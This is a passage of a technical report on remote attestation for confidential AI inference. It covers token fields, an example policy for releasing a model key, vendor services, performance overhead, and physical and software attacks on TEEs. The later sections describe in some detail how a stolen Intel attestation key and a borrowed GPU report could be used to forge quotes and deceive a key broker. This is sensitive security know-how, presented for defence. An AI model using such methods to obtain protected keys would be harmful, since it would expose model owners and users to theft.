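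NVIDIA's current claims have no field for whether confidential mode is on. The draft's GPU entry fills this gap with `ear_nvidia_purpose`, which gives the context of the check. In the sample, its value is "CC-Bounce-Buffer", the ordinary confidential mode with bounce buffers. A GPU can also produce evidence for the operator's own management of the server, and this field lets the broker reject a verdict issued for that purpose.

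The format may still change. The July 2026 version expires on 20 January 2027. The IETF listed the May version as an individual draft with no publication stream assigned, so the format is not an IETF standard.

### "Affirming" for an out-of-date CPU

The draft includes a sample token whose overall status is "affirming" and whose binding field is "true". The sample is not a record from a real server, since its issue date is in October 2022 but it becomes valid in December 2025. Its three entries are also "affirming", although each contains a detail that a careful broker might reject.

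The CPU's status is "OutOfDate", with two Intel security advisories. According to Intel's *Platform TCB*, this means that the platform's software or firmware is behind Intel's latest security update. The entry lists its policy as `tdx-default-v1`. If this policy resembles Intel's built-in default, it does not appraise the platform's status, which would explain the "affirming" result.

A company could still have good reason to accept this CPU. Intel's service applies a new security update to its verdicts immediately, while a cloud provider needs time to patch all its servers. A broker that accepts only "UpToDate" might refuse every server in a cloud for weeks after an update. Intel suggests that relying parties may need to accept an older status within defined limits, and gives examples of how to set them:

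- **A time limit.** One policy accepts an out-of-date platform for seven months after the TCB date in the token. The draft's sample has a TCB date of 14 May 2025 and becomes valid on 2 December 2025, so it would pass with 12 days to spare. Intel's own sample has the same TCB date but was issued in June 2026, so it would fail.
- **A list of advisories.** Another policy accepts a platform only if the customer has approved every advisory in the token. A company that had approved the two in the draft's sample would reject Intel's sample, which lists those two and four more.

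According to a comment in the code for the time limit, a platform must both have an acceptable status and be within the seven months. The code itself accepts a platform that meets either condition, which matches Intel's description of the rule. A company that followed the comment would never accept an out-of-date CPU.

The advisory list is the better test for a valuable model, because the danger depends on the vulnerability. Seven months is a long time to accept a flaw that lets the host read a VM's memory, but the company might tolerate one that affects only a feature it doesn't use. The company can also combine the two rules by approving particular advisories until a fixed date.

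The company also needs to decide whether to accept other statuses, such as "SWHardeningNeeded", which means that the firmware is current but only changes to the VM's software can mitigate a vulnerability. Intel's time-limit policy treats this status as up to date, but the company should accept it only if its approved VM already includes those changes.

### "Affirming" for a partly checked GPU

The GPU entry sorts the parts that the verifier examined, called environments, into three lists. Matched environments agree with NVIDIA's reference values, and mismatched ones conflict with them. The verifier had no reference values to compare with the unmatched environments.

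The sample has two matched environments, no mismatched ones, and two unmatched ones: the GPU's fuses and a group of firmware microcodes. The entry is therefore "affirming" even though half of the listed environments went unchecked.

This doesn't mean that anyone tampered with the GPU, since NVIDIA may not have published values for those environments, or the verifier may not have obtained them. The GPU also checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware at boot, which limits what an attacker could load. But the signature on old, vulnerable firmware may still be valid, and the comparison with reference values is meant to show which firmware is present.

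A strict policy would reject any GPU with an unmatched environment. A more flexible policy could allow specific exceptions, such as unmatched fuses on a particular GPU model, after NVIDIA has explained why it publishes no values for them. The company setting the policy should be more reluctant to make an exception for firmware. Both policies should reject every mismatched environment.

The draft spells these field names with a hyphen in the definitions and an underscore in the sample. A broker that looked for `unmatched-env` in the sample would not find it, and would accept the GPU if it treated a missing list as empty.

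The guest entry has a less obvious problem. It is "affirming" and shows secure boot as enabled, but `tpm_signingdisabled` is true. The draft defines this to mean that the system was not enforcing code signing and could load unsigned programs. The value may mean little here, because the sample VM runs Debian Linux and several of the neighbouring fields describe Windows features, but a broker should still have an explicit rule for it.

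### No hardware changes, and no secrets over NVLink

Kostal and colleagues assume that the VM's hardware stays the same after deployment. The verdict describes the machine as it was when it produced the evidence, and nothing updates the verdict if someone later attaches another GPU. The draft requires the system to block such changes, but the host's operator controls which devices are attached. The company therefore needs measured software in the VM that will not use a new GPU until it has attested the whole machine again.

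This matters for long-running servers. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. The draft's sample token is valid for eight hours and Intel's for five minutes, but neither period limits how long a server can keep a key it has already received.

The draft also assumes that each GPU keeps released secrets within its own isolated environment, and that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. These assumptions suit a model that fits on one GPU, and a server with eight GPUs could run eight separate copies of it.

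Larger models don't fit this assumption. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters across eight B200 GPUs in a TDX virtual machine. At one byte per parameter, its weights need about 397 gigabytes, but each B200 has only 183 gigabytes of usable memory. The model therefore has to be split across GPUs, which must exchange intermediate results for every piece of text they process.

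A split model falls outside the draft's trust model. The draft rules out sharing confidential data as well as released secrets, and the intermediate results that the GPUs exchange come from users' prompts, which are confidential. A narrow reading of the assumption that considers only the weights might allow this exchange, because each GPU can keep its own share of them.

The restriction makes sense for Hopper, which leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted in protected PCIe mode. It is harder to justify for Blackwell, which Nertney and Mandakolathur say encrypts that traffic. Asad and Grunseid's work shows that companies can run split models on the encrypted system, but they tested its speed, not its security.

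The token can't establish whether NVLink encryption is on, because the draft's GPU entry has no dedicated field for it and the draft does not try to describe how data moves within a workload. A company with a split model could still use the format, but it would have to add its own condition, such as approving only a VM whose measured software confirms that encryption is on before loading the weights. A later version of the draft could include the result of that check in the token.

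### Failures without tampering

A GPU can also fail attestation when nobody has attacked it. For example, Google's confidential VMs have a known mismatch in measurement record 9, which Google Cloud says it is working with NVIDIA to fix.

Intel's 2024 sample token shows a mismatch in the same record, on an H100 with driver 535.104.05, but the two mismatches may not have the same cause. NVIDIA's claims no longer identify the failed record, so a broker that receives only a current token could not determine whether a failure involved record 9.

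Repairs can also cause attestation failures. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA's diagnostics permanently disable faulty memory channels by programming fuses in the chip, so that the GPU can stay in service. According to NVIDIA, this changes the GPU's measurements, and drivers before version 550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate. Upgrading the driver solves the problem. NVIDIA says these failures are not a security vulnerability and suggests that customers point their security teams to its advisory. But the advisory can't show that a particular failure came from a repair. If the GPU still fails with the newer driver, the customer should look for another cause.

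A third kind of failure occurs when the verifier finds no reference manifest for a driver or vBIOS version. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says the version may not support confidential computing and advises customers to check the list of supported versions. If a supported version still fails, the guide advises them to stop using it and report the problem.

These failures are more disruptive under an all-or-nothing rule, because one repaired GPU out of eight can keep the whole server from receiving the key. Restarting the VM or upgrading the driver fixes the known causes without weakening the policy. Engineers may be tempted to add an exception for record 9 or let someone approve failures by hand instead, but an exception would also admit a GPU with a real change in that record, and the operator could blame that change on the known issue.

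### An example policy for releasing a model key

The company in the example has an Intel server with one H100 and uses Intel's combined token. Its broker could release the model key only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Intel's signature is valid, the broker obtained the certificate from Intel's published address, and the token has not expired.
2. The company's policy is in the matched list with the right hash, and there are no unmatched policies.
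3. The runtime data contains the nonce that the broker issued for this request and the public key that will encrypt the model key.
4. The VM's measurements equal those of an approved version, and debugging is off.
5. The CPU's status is "UpToDate". The broker may accept "OutOfDate" until a date set by the company's security team, if the team has approved every advisory in the token.
6. The token covers exactly one GPU, an H100. Its overall result is true, its measurement result is "success", its secure boot is on and its debugging is off.
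7. The driver and vBIOS versions are on the company's list, which it bases on NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* and updates when NVIDIA fixes a vulnerability.
8. The GPU's unique identifier is the same as the one that the VM's measured software placed in the runtime data after checking its own GPU.
9. No required field is missing or has an unfamiliar value.

The eighth condition provides the binding that Intel's token lacks, and it depends on the measured software to identify the right GPU. If it used the draft format, the company would also require that the binding field be exactly "true", that the purpose be a confidential mode it has approved, and that every unmatched environment be on its list of exceptions.

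If any condition fails, the broker keeps the key, records the reason and allows the server to try again with a new nonce. Staff can restart the VM or replace its driver, but they can't release the key by hand.

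## Who relies on combined verdicts today, and at what cost?

Several AI services already attest both a CPU and a GPU, mostly to protect their users' prompts. The customer's software checks the evidence and sends the customer's data only if the check passes. Releasing a model's decryption key based on a verdict, as the company plans to do, appears mainly in reference designs and research papers.

### Services that attest both chips

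Cohere, which develops language models, sells a managed service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Encrypted Vault Overview* says the service runs Cohere's own models and open ones such as Gemma and Qwen, and is available in the United States, with the European Union and Canada to follow. The customer runs a small proxy program that checks the deployment and then encrypts each prompt to a public key. The matching private key stays inside the confidential VM.

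According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the verifier depends on the CPU. On Intel TDX, Intel Trust Authority checks the evidence and signs a token, which the proxy validates. On AMD SEV-SNP, the proxy checks the CPU's evidence itself and sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's NRAS. Customers on AMD machines therefore don't depend on Intel, but everyone depends on NVIDIA's verdict on the GPU. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* identifies the AMD machines as Azure confidential VMs.

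Outsiders can repeat much of the check. Cohere publishes the VM's source code and builds it reproducibly, so anyone can rebuild the software and compare the measurements. It also publishes its attestation policies, signs each release and records the signature in a public log. A customer can check whether the policy hash in a result matches the published policy. However, Cohere's *Security Model* says some firmware from the hardware vendors and the cloud provider is closed source, so customers can confirm its version but can't inspect it.

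Cohere's documentation explains how the CPU's report data covers the encryption key, but not how the GPU's report is tied to the same VM, so a customer worried about borrowed reports has reason to ask. Cohere also treats an "OutOfDate" Intel CPU as a warning, not a failure. The proxy's check protects the prompts. The green shield in Cohere's web app only displays a status, because nothing connects it to the customer's own session.

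NEAR AI, which runs open models on confidential hardware, gives customers evidence from both the CPU and the GPU. As NEAR AI describes the procedure, the customer creates a nonce and receives a TDX quote and GPU evidence. The customer checks the quote with an open-source tool, sends the GPU evidence to NRAS, and confirms that the quote and the GPU evidence both contain the nonce. The quote also covers the address of a signing key, which the customer can use to check the signature on each answer. The shared nonce is the only link between the two chips, and it does not by itself rule out a borrowed report.

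In August 2026, NEAR AI (2026) added tokens from Intel Trust Authority so that customers no longer had to rely on the operator's own check. Its announcement describes Intel checking the TDX quote and doesn't mention the GPU. NEAR AI suggests that key brokers could release decryption keys in return for such a token, but they would still have to check the GPU separately.

Phala has a public address where anyone can request evidence about its gateway, which receives prompts and passes them to the server running the model. Phala tells customers to check the gateway's TDX quote and confirm that it covers their nonce and the gateway's keys. The evidence about the model's server varies by provider, so a customer who checks only the gateway may learn nothing about the GPU. Phala offers an online tool for decoding quotes, but also points to software that customers can run themselves so that they don't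 have to rely on the provider's own answer.

### Apple on Google's servers, and Google on its own chips

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres until June 2026, when Apple began extending it to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists Intel CPUs with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) identifies the GPUs as Blackwell models.

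Apple adds two safeguards to the ordinary CPU and GPU checks. It requires attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. It also keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware in the service. The composite platform profile by Sun and colleagues requires a trusted record of this kind but leaves undefined who should write it. Apple, as the customer, keeps the record itself rather than relying on the cloud operator to do so. Apple didn't specify in its announcement whether the record pairs each GPU with a particular CPU.

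Users' devices trust only software that Apple has approved. To let outsiders check that software, Apple promises to publish every binary and give researchers tools and access to live servers in a research mode. Google says the two companies also built an open-source version of the host software. In June, Apple called the service a preview and said it would add the full set of protections gradually over the summer. NVIDIA said the service was already using its GPUs, so it was running before all the protections were in place.

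Google's Private AI Compute relies much more on Google's own hardware. Google describes a front-end server that runs in an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine and opens encrypted channels to model servers. Those servers use TPUs, Google's AI chips, on a platform secured by Titan, its security chip. Google admits a server only after it passes attestation, and trust passes from one server to the next. No NVIDIA verdict is needed because there is no NVIDIA GPU to attest, but Google makes both the AI chip and the security chip and also operates the service.

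Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system. NCC Group (2025) spent 21 person-days on the architecture and another 20 on cryptography, including the attestation between front-end services and other parts of the system. Such a review gives users an outside opinion of the design, but they can't repeat it for each prompt they send.

### What CENSUS could verify on Google Cloud

A company that wants to run its own model needs to rent the machines directly. In April 2025, CENSUS reported its test of the combination in the example, a TDX virtual machine with an H100, which Google offered only in private preview at the time. Besides checking signatures, CENSUS tried to find out where the expected measurements come from and whether a customer can calculate them independently.

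The team built a VM image from Ubuntu 24.04, with the kernel, initial file system and command line bundled into one file. It then worked out the expected values from the VM's event log and compared them with the quote. It also tried to rebuild Intel's own components from source.

| Component | Result |
|---|---|
| Virtual firmware (MRTD) | CENSUS reproduced the value with a Google tool, but Google does not publish the firmware's source code. |
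| Firmware configuration (RTMR0) | CENSUS did not calculate this in advance, because the value is harder to predict. |
| Boot software (RTMR1) | The value matched exactly. |
| RTMR2 | The register stayed at zero, as CENSUS expected for an image that boots without a separate boot loader. |
| Intel's quoting enclave | CENSUS rebuilt it from source and got the same hash as Intel's signed version. |
| Intel's TDX module | Intel offered no way to rebuild it and check its hash. |
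| GPU firmware | NRAS checked the evidence, and CENSUS applied its own policy to the result. |
| GPU driver | The GPU's evidence did not cover it. |

The customer could therefore confirm its own software and one of Intel's components from source, but had to accept a hash for the TDX module, which isolates the VM from the host. This requires more trust in Intel than accepting its signature on a program that anyone can rebuild.

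CENSUS also found a bug in Intel's attestation service and reported it to Intel. CENSUS gives no details, but the bug supports its advice not to rely on Intel's verdict alone. The deployment guide specified version 550 of the NVIDIA driver, and the newer version 565 crashed the VM's kernel, so a broker that always required the latest driver could have rejected every working machine. CENSUS also couldn't divide the H100 among several VMs, and didn't establish whether the cause was Google's configuration, the hardware or the driver.

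Google has since made the machines generally available. *From clicks to clusters* (Young and Lugani) lists a version with one H100 in three zones, two in the United States and one in Europe, and notes that Intel Trust Authority now has a free tier. In June 2026, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala) announced that H100 support and the option to use Intel Trust Authority as the verifier were generally available in Confidential Space, Google's environment for organisations that want to pool data without showing it to each other or to Google. Machines with AMD CPUs and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs were still in preview.

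Google has also expanded its own verifier. According to its documentation, it supports only AMD SEV on ordinary confidential VMs, but Young and Lugani say it checks TDX measurements in Confidential Space. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists a field for the GPU's confidential mode, marked as a preview.

Even after these changes, it is unclear whether Intel's combined check, which failed for CENSUS, now works on Google Cloud. Lugani and Narjala describe Intel verifying the Confidential Space environment but don't say whether this includes the GPU. The draft format by Kostal and colleagues is evidence of a plan for Azure, but it doesn't show that customers can use such a service.

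### Designs that protect the model as well

AI developers have their own reason to want attestation, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists the security of model weights and the privacy of user data as the two main reasons to adopt the technology. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it is "researching and building" the technology.

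In the accompanying paper, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, consider two ways to include an AI chip. Anthropic could use a chip that supports confidential computing, as NVIDIA's recent GPUs do, or extend the protection of a CPU's enclave to a chip that does not. Irregular says the paper sets out design principles and security considerations. The paper does not show that Claude runs this way today.

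The forum essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that encrypting the weights would force a thief to break the same protections that guard users' queries. The developer and its users would then share an interest in strong protection, but a single flaw could expose both the weights and the queries.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* gives a reference design for developers who let someone else run their models. The developer supplies a VM image and an encrypted model, and the operator starts the image on its own machines. The key that decrypts the model enters the VM only after attestation. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents a working research prototype that runs on Intel TDX and an H100. It includes combined attestation, an encrypted connection for users and a tamper-proof record of the software.

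| Service or design | Status | Who checks the evidence | What a pass unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | On sale in the United States | The customer's proxy or Intel for the CPU, NVIDIA for the GPU | Prompts |
| NEAR AI | On sale | The customer or Intel for the CPU, NVIDIA for the GPU | Prompts |
| Phala | Public service | The customer for the gateway. GPU checks vary. | Prompts |
| Apple on Google Cloud | In preview in summer 2026 | Users' devices accept only software that Apple has approved | Users' requests |
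| Google's Private AI Compute | Google's own system, reviewed in 2025 | Google's servers check one another | Users' requests |
| Google Cloud machines with an H100 | Generally available | The customer chooses | Whatever the customer's policy covers |
| Anthropic | Design paper | Depends on the implementation | Prompts and model weights |
| *OpenPcc* | Research prototype | Depends on the implementation | Prompts |

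### From one machine to a cluster

If the company's model became popular, it would need many servers, and each would have to know which of the others it could trust. C8s, the design by Asad and colleagues for Kubernetes clusters, uses attestation to decide which machines may join. A central program called the Certificate Distribution Service (CDS) acts as the verifier. Kubernetes groups containers into units called pods, and a new pod joins as follows:

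1. The pod requests admission, and the CDS attests its confidential VM, whose evidence covers a public key that the pod has just generated. If the machine has a GPU, the CDS checks the GPU's evidence too.
2. If everything passes, the CDS issues a certificate for the pod's key.
3. Other pods accept connections only from pods with such a certificate. The CDS can also give the new pod the key to an encrypted model.

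The verdict therefore lets a pod join the cluster as well as unlock the model. Pods rely on the certificate, so they don't have to examine one another's evidence.

Kubernetes' own control software stays outside the trusted part, since a cloud provider often runs it. It can ask a machine to start any program, but software inside the confidential VM refuses programs that the owner hasn't approved. This second check is necessary because a pod usually downloads its container after the VM has started, so the launch measurement doesn't include it. Asad and colleagues suggest putting either a list of approved containers or the customer's public signing key into the measured configuration. The list is stricter, but a signing key lets the customer approve new containers without changing the measurements. A third option, encrypting the container, keeps its contents private but doesn't prove which container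 is running.

The company would also have to choose how much each confidential VM contains. By default, C8s gives every pod its own VM, so one pod can't read another's memory. Because of the limit of one VM per confidential GPU, each pod then needs a whole GPU or a hardware partition of one. Alternatively, one VM can cover a whole machine so that its pods can share the GPU, but then only the operating system separates them. That may be acceptable if the pods all belong to one company, but it is risky if they belong to competitors.

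The whole cluster depends on the CDS, because an attacker who took it over could admit any machine and hand out the model keys. To limit this risk, C8s runs the CDS in a confidential VM that customers can attest. Asad and colleagues also assume that whoever owns the building and the hardware will not attack the machines physically. In a public cloud, that owner usually also runs the hypervisor, which C8s treats as hostile. Asad and colleagues work for Confidential.ai, which develops C8s, and their paper presents the design without an independent test of it.

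### How much slower confidential mode is

Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third of a GPU's output. Schambach and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on one H200, comparing a TDX virtual machine using a GPU in confidential mode with an ordinary VM and GPU. Prompts and answers were each 128 tokens (short pieces of text) long. They report that throughput overhead fell from 62.8 percent to 35.0 percent as the batch, the number of requests processed together, grew from 1 to 64.

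The overheads of 35 to 63 percent seem to express how much faster the unprotected machine was, not how much of its output the GPU lost. On that reading, confidential mode reduced throughput by 26 to 39 percent. This is consistent with the result at the largest batch size, where the time between tokens rose by 35.2 percent, which would reduce throughput by about 26 percent.

Asad and Grunseid ran a similar comparison on Blackwell B200s, changing only the confidential-computing settings and keeping the same host, disks and GPUs. Their percentages measure lost throughput.

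| Workload on B200s | GPUs | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard serving software, 16 to 64 simultaneous requests | 1 | 34 to 39% |
| Nemotron 120B, a design that avoids the main software delay | 1 | 2 to 3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified serving software, 1 to 32 simultaneous requests | 1 | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), modified software, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same model and answer length | 8 | About 3% |
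| The same model, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14% |
| Training models of 41 to 43 billion parameters | 8 | 10 to 13% |

The Qwen3-8B result is close to the corrected range for the H200, even though it was measured on a Blackwell GPU, which is a generation newer. This suggests that model size and serving software, rather than the change from Hopper to Blackwell, explain most of the gap between the two papers' headline figures.

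Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown to communication between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU's calculations run at almost full speed, but each command from the CPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it travels through an encrypted channel. Generating one token can take nearly 200 commands. In a test with another small model, confidential mode added 2.28 milliseconds to each step, close to what 185 commands at 12 microseconds each would add. The delay matters less with larger batches, which produce more tokens per step for the same delay, and with larger models, which spend longer calculating.

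Software can avoid much of this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and letting the GPU replay it. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long when the CPU sent the commands individually, but only 4 percent longer when the GPU replayed them.

The standard version of SGLang, the serving software in the Qwen3-8B test, has another problem. It normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but confidential mode forces the GPU to wait for the copy to finish. The modified version hands the copying to a separate worker so the GPU can continue. On one GPU, this removed almost all of the loss, although requests with long prompts and long answers still lost up to 6.5 percent.

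Schambach and colleagues instead attribute their overhead to the extra copying through bounce buffers. Larger batches should help under either explanation, so the H200 results don't show which is right. Asad and Grunseid have the stronger evidence, because they measured the delay per command and then removed most of the loss by changing the software. But they did not test an H200, so it is uncertain how much of the loss the same changes would recover there. They also work for Confidential.ai, which benefits if customers expect low overhead. Most of their individual measurements vary by about two percentage points between runs.

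A company that loses 35 percent of throughput has to rent 54 percent more GPU time to do the same work, while one that loses 3 percent has to rent about 3 percent more. A company that serves a small model with standard software should plan for something near the higher figure until it has tested its own workload.

Models that span several GPUs slow down further on Blackwell, because the GPUs encrypt the data they exchange. Asad and Grunseid found that bandwidth between GPUs fell by 10 to 18 percent and that small transfers took about four times as long. The effect depends on how the company divides the model. When the GPUs shared the work of a layer that compares every part of the text with every other part, the loss grew from 9 to 14.5 percent as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With a different model, divided in a way that avoided this exchange, the loss shrank from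 11 to 2 percent as prompts lengthened.

Starting a server also takes longer. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, data moved from the CPU to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, compared with 51.6 without it. At those rates, loading 70 gigabytes of weights would take 20 seconds instead of less than two. Another of their tests reached about 10 gigabytes per second, which would reduce the time to seven seconds. Either way, loading would take longer than attesting both chips, which took Schambach and colleagues roughly one second.

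## What happens when an attestation key leaks or a server is physically attacked?

The company's policy for releasing its model key assumes that only a genuine Intel processor can produce a valid quote. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix announced an attack, TEE.fail, that breaks this assumption. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they obtained a key that let them forge quotes for confidential VMs that did not exist.

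### Forged quotes from an up-to-date machine

The TEE.fail attack uses an interposer, a device that sits between a processor and its memory modules and records the traffic. The processor encrypts that traffic, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, and the resulting patterns can reveal secrets. In *Poster*, a conference summary of the attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report that they extracted the PCK, the processor-specific key that Intel certifies, from a server that Intel rated "UpToDate" at the time.

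With the PCK, the researchers could certify attestation keys that no Intel quoting enclave had generated, and use them to sign any measurements they chose. One forged quote contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum essay by an engineer at the blockchain developer Ritual. The stolen key also works on any computer, so a thief no longer needs the server it came from.

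Earlier work had put the cost of recording memory traffic at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues bought their equipment second-hand and say that hobbyists could do the same.

Two related attacks on DDR4, an older type of memory, came shortly before TEE.fail. WireTap recovered a key that could forge quotes for Intel SGX. Battering RAM made several memory addresses refer to the same physical location and used the overlap to extract secrets. TEE.fail works on DDR5, the memory in current TDX servers. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. The H100 servers that CENSUS tested on Google Cloud use the fourth generation.

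The researchers then tried the stolen key on dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running containers in TDX virtual machines. They presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a programming notebook host and a language model front end, passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection.

### Why the attack needed no GPU key

The NVIDIA report was genuine, and the researchers did not extract a key from any GPU. They didn't need one, because only the CPU's evidence ties a GPU report to a particular machine, and anyone who can forge a CPU quote can fake that evidence. The researchers told SecurityWeek (*New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*) that NVIDIA's GPU protection uses the confidential VM as its trust anchor, so breaking the VM's attestation also breaks the GPU's.

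A thief could use the same method against the company's key broker. The forged quote would show debugging as off and contain the approved measurements, which anyone who has seen an earlier quote can copy. Its report data would cover the broker's nonce, the thief's public key and the identifier of a borrowed H100, which would sign a report with the right nonce. Intel's service checks quotes against the same certificates, so it would presumably sign a token that met all nine of the company's conditions. The broker would then encrypt the model key to the thief's public key.

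TDISP would not prevent this, because a remote verifier learns about the VM's link to its GPU from the CPU's evidence, which the thief controls.

A server's main memory is easier to attack than the GPU's, even though the processor encrypts it, because it sits in removable modules. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory and that the B100 generation does. But the GPU's memory sits inside the chip's package, and Gu and colleagues note that opening the package is likely to destroy the chip.

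On AMD's Zen 5 servers, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential VM, but they do not report extracting AMD's attestation key. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) attributes Intel's exposure to SGX and TDX holding their attestation keys in main memory. On AMD, TEE.fail therefore endangered the data on the attacked server, while an attacker who steals a key from one Intel server can deceive customers anywhere.

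Moving Intel's keys out of main memory would not be a complete fix either. Chuang and colleagues also took a secret directly from an SGX enclave on the Secret blockchain network, without using the stolen attestation key. They used it to get the master key to all the network's confidential data.

### Are the vendors right to exclude physical attacks?

Intel responded that physical attacks like TEE.fail remain out of scope. AMD took the same position, and the Ritual engineer's essay says AMD planned no firmware update. Intel told the researchers that it could not fix the memory encryption with a microcode update, so affected processors will remain vulnerable while they are in use.

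The weakness arose because Intel gave up some encryption strength to protect up to a terabyte of memory on servers. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier SGX processors for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, which is too little for a large language model.

The researchers accept that the vendors designed server TEEs for data centres where the operator provides physical security. But they object that many services use TEEs precisely so that customers don't have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let any machine, anywhere, join if it can present a valid quote. One of the targets, BuilderNet, uses TDX to help assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and profit from seeing users' trades early.

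Which side is right depends on who holds the server:

- **A customer of a large cloud** can reasonably accept the vendors' position. An attacker would have to carry equipment past guards and biometric checks, install it in a running server and avoid notice. An insider could still do it, and the Ritual engineer warns that a government could secretly compel a provider to cooperate.
- **A user of an anonymous host** should side with the researchers. The host owns the server, has unlimited time with it and may profit from reading the data.
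- **A user of someone else's AI service** may not know which of these cases applies. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, point out that a service's operator knows where its servers are, but its users have no cryptographic way to check.

The company in the example rents from a large cloud, but the cloud provider's guards protect it only if its decryption key goes to a machine in that cloud. Someone who had copied the encrypted weights could buy a used Intel server, steal its PCK and use it to send the broker a forged quote from home.

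SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a related problem. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert an encrypted connection that relies on attestation from a legitimate server to a compromised one, because attestation checks the server's software but not its location. They tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this relaying. Sakurai argues that if the evidence covers the server's certificate, relaying works only when a private key has leaked. On that view, the company's practice of encrypting to an attested public key is sound until someone steals a private key, and TEE.fail made such theft cheap.

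### The attacks of 2026

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) disclosed another attack on DDR5 servers. It uses a small, cheap device that drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. On Intel TDX, the researchers used it to put a confidential VM into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. Requiring debug mode to be off gives little protection if the attacker can forge the report used to check it. The device also interferes with AMD's confidential VMs. It runs at the memory's normal speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

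Other attacks published in 2026 need no physical access, so a guarded building offers no protection against them. They all affect AMD:

- *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack in which a malicious hypervisor can read and change a confidential VM's memory or forge valid attestation reports.
- *SKYFALL* shows that privileged software on the host can recover data from a confidential VM through traces left in the processor's cache. AMD assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-40671.
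- Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan chip derives its attestation keys. Milan was AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP.

These attacks fall within AMD's advertised threat model, because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a hostile hypervisor. They matter for AI workloads because Azure's confidential H100 machines use AMD CPUs. A customer should ask which processor generation and firmware version a cloud uses, and whether AMD has fixed each flaw for that combination.

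### What researchers found in NVIDIA's protection

Besides scanning the H100's registers, Gu and colleagues traced how data moves between the GPU and a confidential VM, and looked for anything that a hostile host could read or change. They identified six paths:

| Path | What a hostile host could learn or change |
|---|---|
| Commands from the driver to the GPU's control processor | The host can follow the progress of commands. By changing unprotected queue markers, it might reorder, repeat or drop them. |
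| Memory transfers through the control processor | Large transfers take longer, so timing can reveal their size. |
| Reports of memory faults | The host can see when a new fault occurs. The researchers rate this risk as low. |
| Memory shared between CPU and GPU programs | Some queue structures are unprotected. Signatures on the commands may prevent misuse. |
| Erasing freed GPU memory | The host can read the erase commands and tamper with the signal that the job is done. |
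| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on the GPU | Unknown, because the relevant software is closed source. |

The confirmed leaks involve metadata, timing and coordination signals, not the encrypted contents. They could help a host work out what a model is doing and, in some cases, interfere with it. The gap in the last row may matter more, because CUDA carries the weights and prompts. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA's software fetch the encryption keys it would need to protect this data, but they could not see how it used them, so their account of this path is an informed guess.

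They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. They recommended encrypting the metadata and making transfer times less revealing. Their paper's main text does not mention a reply or a fix from NVIDIA. They tested a single H100 with drivers from the 550 and 570 series, so their findings may not apply to newer drivers, Blackwell or servers with several GPUs.

### Revocation and firmware updates

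If Intel learns that someone has stolen a PCK, it can revoke that processor's certificate without affecting other processors. But a forged quote looks like any other valid quote, so Intel may never find out about the theft. Revoking the borrowed GPU's certificate would not help either, because that GPU has not been compromised.

A firmware update gives an Intel processor a new PCK, because the processor derives the key partly from its firmware's security version. If the broker requires the latest version, a key stolen before the update stops working. This helps when a thief had only brief access. But an owner who wants to cheat can install the update and repeat the attack, because the update does not change the memory encryption.

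Whether Intel's plan to drop SGX helps depends on where the replacement keeps its keys, and Tom's Hardware does not say in its headline.

AMD's updates rely on a chain of hashes. In simplified form, the chip stores a root secret and calculates the secret for firmware version *v* as follows:

secret for version *v* = root secret, hashed 255 − *v* times

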